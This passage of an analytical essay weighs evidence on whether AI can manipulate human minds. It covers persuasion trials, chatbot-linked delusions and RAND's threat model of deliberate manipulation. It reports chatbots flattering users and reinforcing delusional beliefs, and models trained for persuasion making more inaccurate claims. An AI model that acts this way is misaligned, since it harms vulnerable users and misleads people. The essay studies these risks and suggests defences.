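All these methods share a technical weakness. Searching for extreme effects tends to produce unusual inputs, and a model of human behaviour or brain activity is usually least accurate on inputs unlike those used to build it. The monkey researchers' model was nearly 90% accurate at predicting responses to natural images but only about 54% accurate for the artificial ones. When Tuckute and colleagues rewrote sentences instead of choosing existing ones, they could raise the response but not lower it, probably because many of the rewritten sentences resembled word lists,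 which their system had never learned to handle.

Someone attacking an open-weight model can avoid this problem by running the search on the model itself. Better models of the brain would narrow the difference, and the ones used in these experiments are now old. But a language model that writes better does not necessarily predict a person's brain activity better.

### Conversations that change beliefs

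Conversation is a more promising way to change beliefs than altered images, because it can respond to a person's reasons. Costello, Pennycook and Rand (2024) tested conversation on 2,190 Americans who believed in a conspiracy theory. Each participant explained their evidence, and GPT-4 Turbo then argued against it over three rounds. Belief in the theory fell by about 20% on average, and the effect lasted at least two months. Beliefs changed much less in a comparison group that discussed an unrelated subject.

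This is strong evidence that a short conversation with an AI model can cause a lasting change in belief, even among people with firm views. But it is not evidence of a human jailbreak, because participants could examine and reject the model's arguments, and a more accurate view of the world was probably in their interests. The change was also partial. A 20% reduction would take someone's confidence in a theory from 80% to 64%.

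Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025), in *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, tested political persuasion on a much larger scale. In three experiments with 76,977 people, they used 19 language models to argue about 707 issues. They also checked the accuracy of 466,769 claims the models made.

The researchers found that further training for persuasion increased a model's persuasive effect by up to 51%, and changing its instructions increased it by up to 27%. Making the model larger or tailoring its arguments to the individual mattered less. These percentages compare one version of a model with another and are not the share of people who changed their minds. For example, if an ordinary model moved people's opinions by 8 points on a 100-point scale, a 51% increase would bring the effect to about 12 points.

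The more persuasive methods worked by getting the models to use more information in their arguments, but they also made the models less accurate. A developer who trains a model only to persuade is therefore likely to get one that misleads people more often. This doesn't prove that false claims are more persuasive than true ones, because a model that has to make many claims may run out of good evidence.

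The trade-off also suggests a possible defence, because a political argument contains claims that people can check against other sources, unlike a jailbreak made of meaningless text. However, a model can produce claims much faster than a person can check them. The training methods also matter for safeguards, because anyone with an open-weight model can train it for persuasion, and a commercial developer could do so without any user knowing.

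### Delusions among chatbot users

The most serious reported effects on people's minds were unplanned. Doctors and journalists have described people whose delusions began or got worse during long conversations with chatbots. Delusions are false beliefs that a person holds firmly despite strong evidence against them, and they are common in psychosis, a loss of contact with reality. Many call these cases "AI psychosis".

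Feehly's *Truth, Romance and the Divine* describes an early King's College London study of 17 reported cases. The think tank RAND later counted 49 documented cases, according to Kiplinger's *A Scary Emerging AI Threat*.

Case reports can help people recognise a problem and work out how it might happen, but they are poor evidence of cause. A person who is becoming psychotic may stop sleeping, stop taking medication and start talking to a chatbot all night. The chatbot could have caused the illness, made it worse or merely given the person somewhere to express it. Published cases are also likely to be unusually dramatic, so they can't show how common the problem is.

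Health records include cases that newspapers would never have covered. *“AI psychosis” appears rare but real* (Dolan, 2026) reports on a review of electronic records at a large medical centre, which linked chatbots to worsening psychotic symptoms in a small fraction of mental health patients. In 61% of the cases identified, the patient was in a first episode of psychosis.

This suggests that people in a first episode may be especially vulnerable, but the percentage alone isn't enough to show it. If 61% of all the centre's patients with psychosis were in their first episode, the chatbot cases would be no different from the rest. First-episode patients may also be younger and use chatbots more. Doctors can record a link only if they ask about chatbots or the patient mentions them, so the review may have missed some cases.

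Conversation records show the chatbot's role more clearly. *Huge Study of Chats Between Delusional Users and AI Finds Alarming Patterns* (Harrison Dupré, 2026) describes an analysis in which chatbots frequently reinforced delusional and even dangerous beliefs. This is good evidence that the safeguards of the time often failed to stop chatbots from agreeing with people who needed help. It is weaker evidence that the agreement made users more ill, because showing that would require comparing them with similar people whose chatbots had disagreed.

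*The Chatbot Delusion Crisis* reports that researchers at MIT simulated the problem by having language models play people with conditions such as depression. This kind of simulation can test how a chatbot responds to warning signs without putting anyone at risk, but it can't show how a real person would react to the chatbot's answer.

Anthropic has studied ordinary conversations with Claude for signs that the model might weaken people's judgment. Futurism reports that moderate or severe "disempowerment potential" became more common over time, though the researchers could not explain why. They measured potential rather than confirmed harm, and only among Claude's consumer users.

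None of this evidence is causal, unlike the evidence Costello and colleagues obtained by assigning people to different conversations. Researchers could not ethically try to make people delusional, but they could randomly give consenting users either a standard chatbot or one trained to question implausible beliefs, then compare the two groups over several months. If the second group had fewer or milder delusions, that would be good evidence that the standard chatbot had contributed to delusions in the first group.

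### Whether someone could cause delusions on purpose

The RAND report *Manipulating Minds* examined whether a hostile government or group could deliberately use chatbots to cause psychosis. It describes the leading explanation for the reported cases as a feedback loop in which the chatbot tends to agree with the user, the user becomes more confident and says more, and the chatbot agrees with the stronger claim.

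A simple calculation shows why such a loop might harm a few people and leave most unaffected. Suppose the first exchange adds 1 to the log-odds of a false belief, and each later exchange adds $k$ times as much as the one before. If $k$ is less than 1, the total increase approaches

$$\frac{1}{1-k}$$

Someone who starts 1% confident would end up about 7% confident if $k$ were 0.5, but more than 99% confident if $k$ were 0.9. A moderate difference in how strongly people respond to agreement could therefore determine whether an idea remains a passing thought or becomes a delusion. Nobody has measured $k$ in real users, and a person's confidence may not grow this regularly.

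The loop is also poorly suited to producing a particular belief, because it strengthens whatever the user brings to the conversation. Someone with a jailbreak for a model can usually specify the answer they want, but an attacker relying on a feedback loop might make a vulnerable person more unstable without being able to predict what that person would believe or do.

RAND found the evidence too sparse and uneven to confirm the loop or estimate how many people are affected. Most people in documented reports had earlier mental health conditions or delusions, although a minority may have had none. RAND expects the most plausible accidental cases to be limited in scale and thinks they are unlikely to be concentrated among people who could affect national security. HSToday's *AI-Induced Psychosis Raises New Questions for National Security* also describes the near-term risk as limited.

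RAND was more concerned about deliberate attempts to influence particular people or groups whose impaired judgment could affect national security. It also considered a future AI system that pursued harmful goals of its own. In all these scenarios, technical, psychological, commercial and strategic obstacles would limit the damage. RAND was assessing what might happen and had no experiment showing that an attacker could succeed.

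RAND recommends that doctors ask patients about heavy chatbot use, and that developers measure and publish how often their models reinforce delusions. Both steps would be useful even without any attackers. The second would treat reinforcing delusions as a safety failure that red teams can test for, just as they test whether a model will help with a weapon.

### Personal data and long contact

The case against a human jailbreak that works on almost anyone is fairly strong. Nobody has found the human equivalent of a few lines of text that reliably defeat a model's safeguards. Altered images had only a small effect on people with unlimited viewing time, and the larger effects in games and conversations came through ordinary learning and reasoning.

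As with tests of models, an unsuccessful search is weak evidence that there is nothing to find. The experiments on people were also short, and in most of them the researchers knew little about the participants. A chatbot that someone has used every day for years may have far more information about their fears, relationships and habits. It can also adjust to their reactions, as the opponent did in the game with two squares.

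In the trial by Hackenburg and colleagues, tailoring mattered less than the model's training and instructions, which is a reason to doubt that personal data would make an enormous difference. But the trial tested opinions on political issues, where the same evidence may persuade many kinds of people. Personal data might matter more to someone trying to exploit a private fear or isolate a person from friends. Fraudsters already use personal information this way, though it usually takes sustained effort and often fails.

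The effect of repeated conversations depends on how quickly each change fades. If every conversation moves someone's opinion by 2 points and half of the total shift fades before the next, the shift will never exceed 4 points. If only a tenth fades, it can approach 20 points. The two-month effect in the conspiracy study suggests that some changes fade slowly. But that study measured a single conversation, and later ones might add less because the person has already heard the best arguments.

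Developers may also be running a kind of search for ways to steer people, without intending to manipulate anyone. They train chatbots partly on people's ratings, and people often like answers that agree with them. In April 2025 OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o because it made the model too flattering and agreeable. Although the training did not reward delusion itself, rewarding approval could have made the model more dangerous for someone whose beliefs needed challenging. This is a more immediate concern than a secret phrase or image, and developers can address it by changing what they reward.

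Even a very rare effect could harm many people if enough people used the same chatbot. If a chatbot had 100 million users and made one in 100,000 of them seriously delusional, 1,000 people would be affected. But an attacker who wanted to influence a particular official would have little use for a method that worked on one person in 100,000, unless they could tell in advance that the official was vulnerable.
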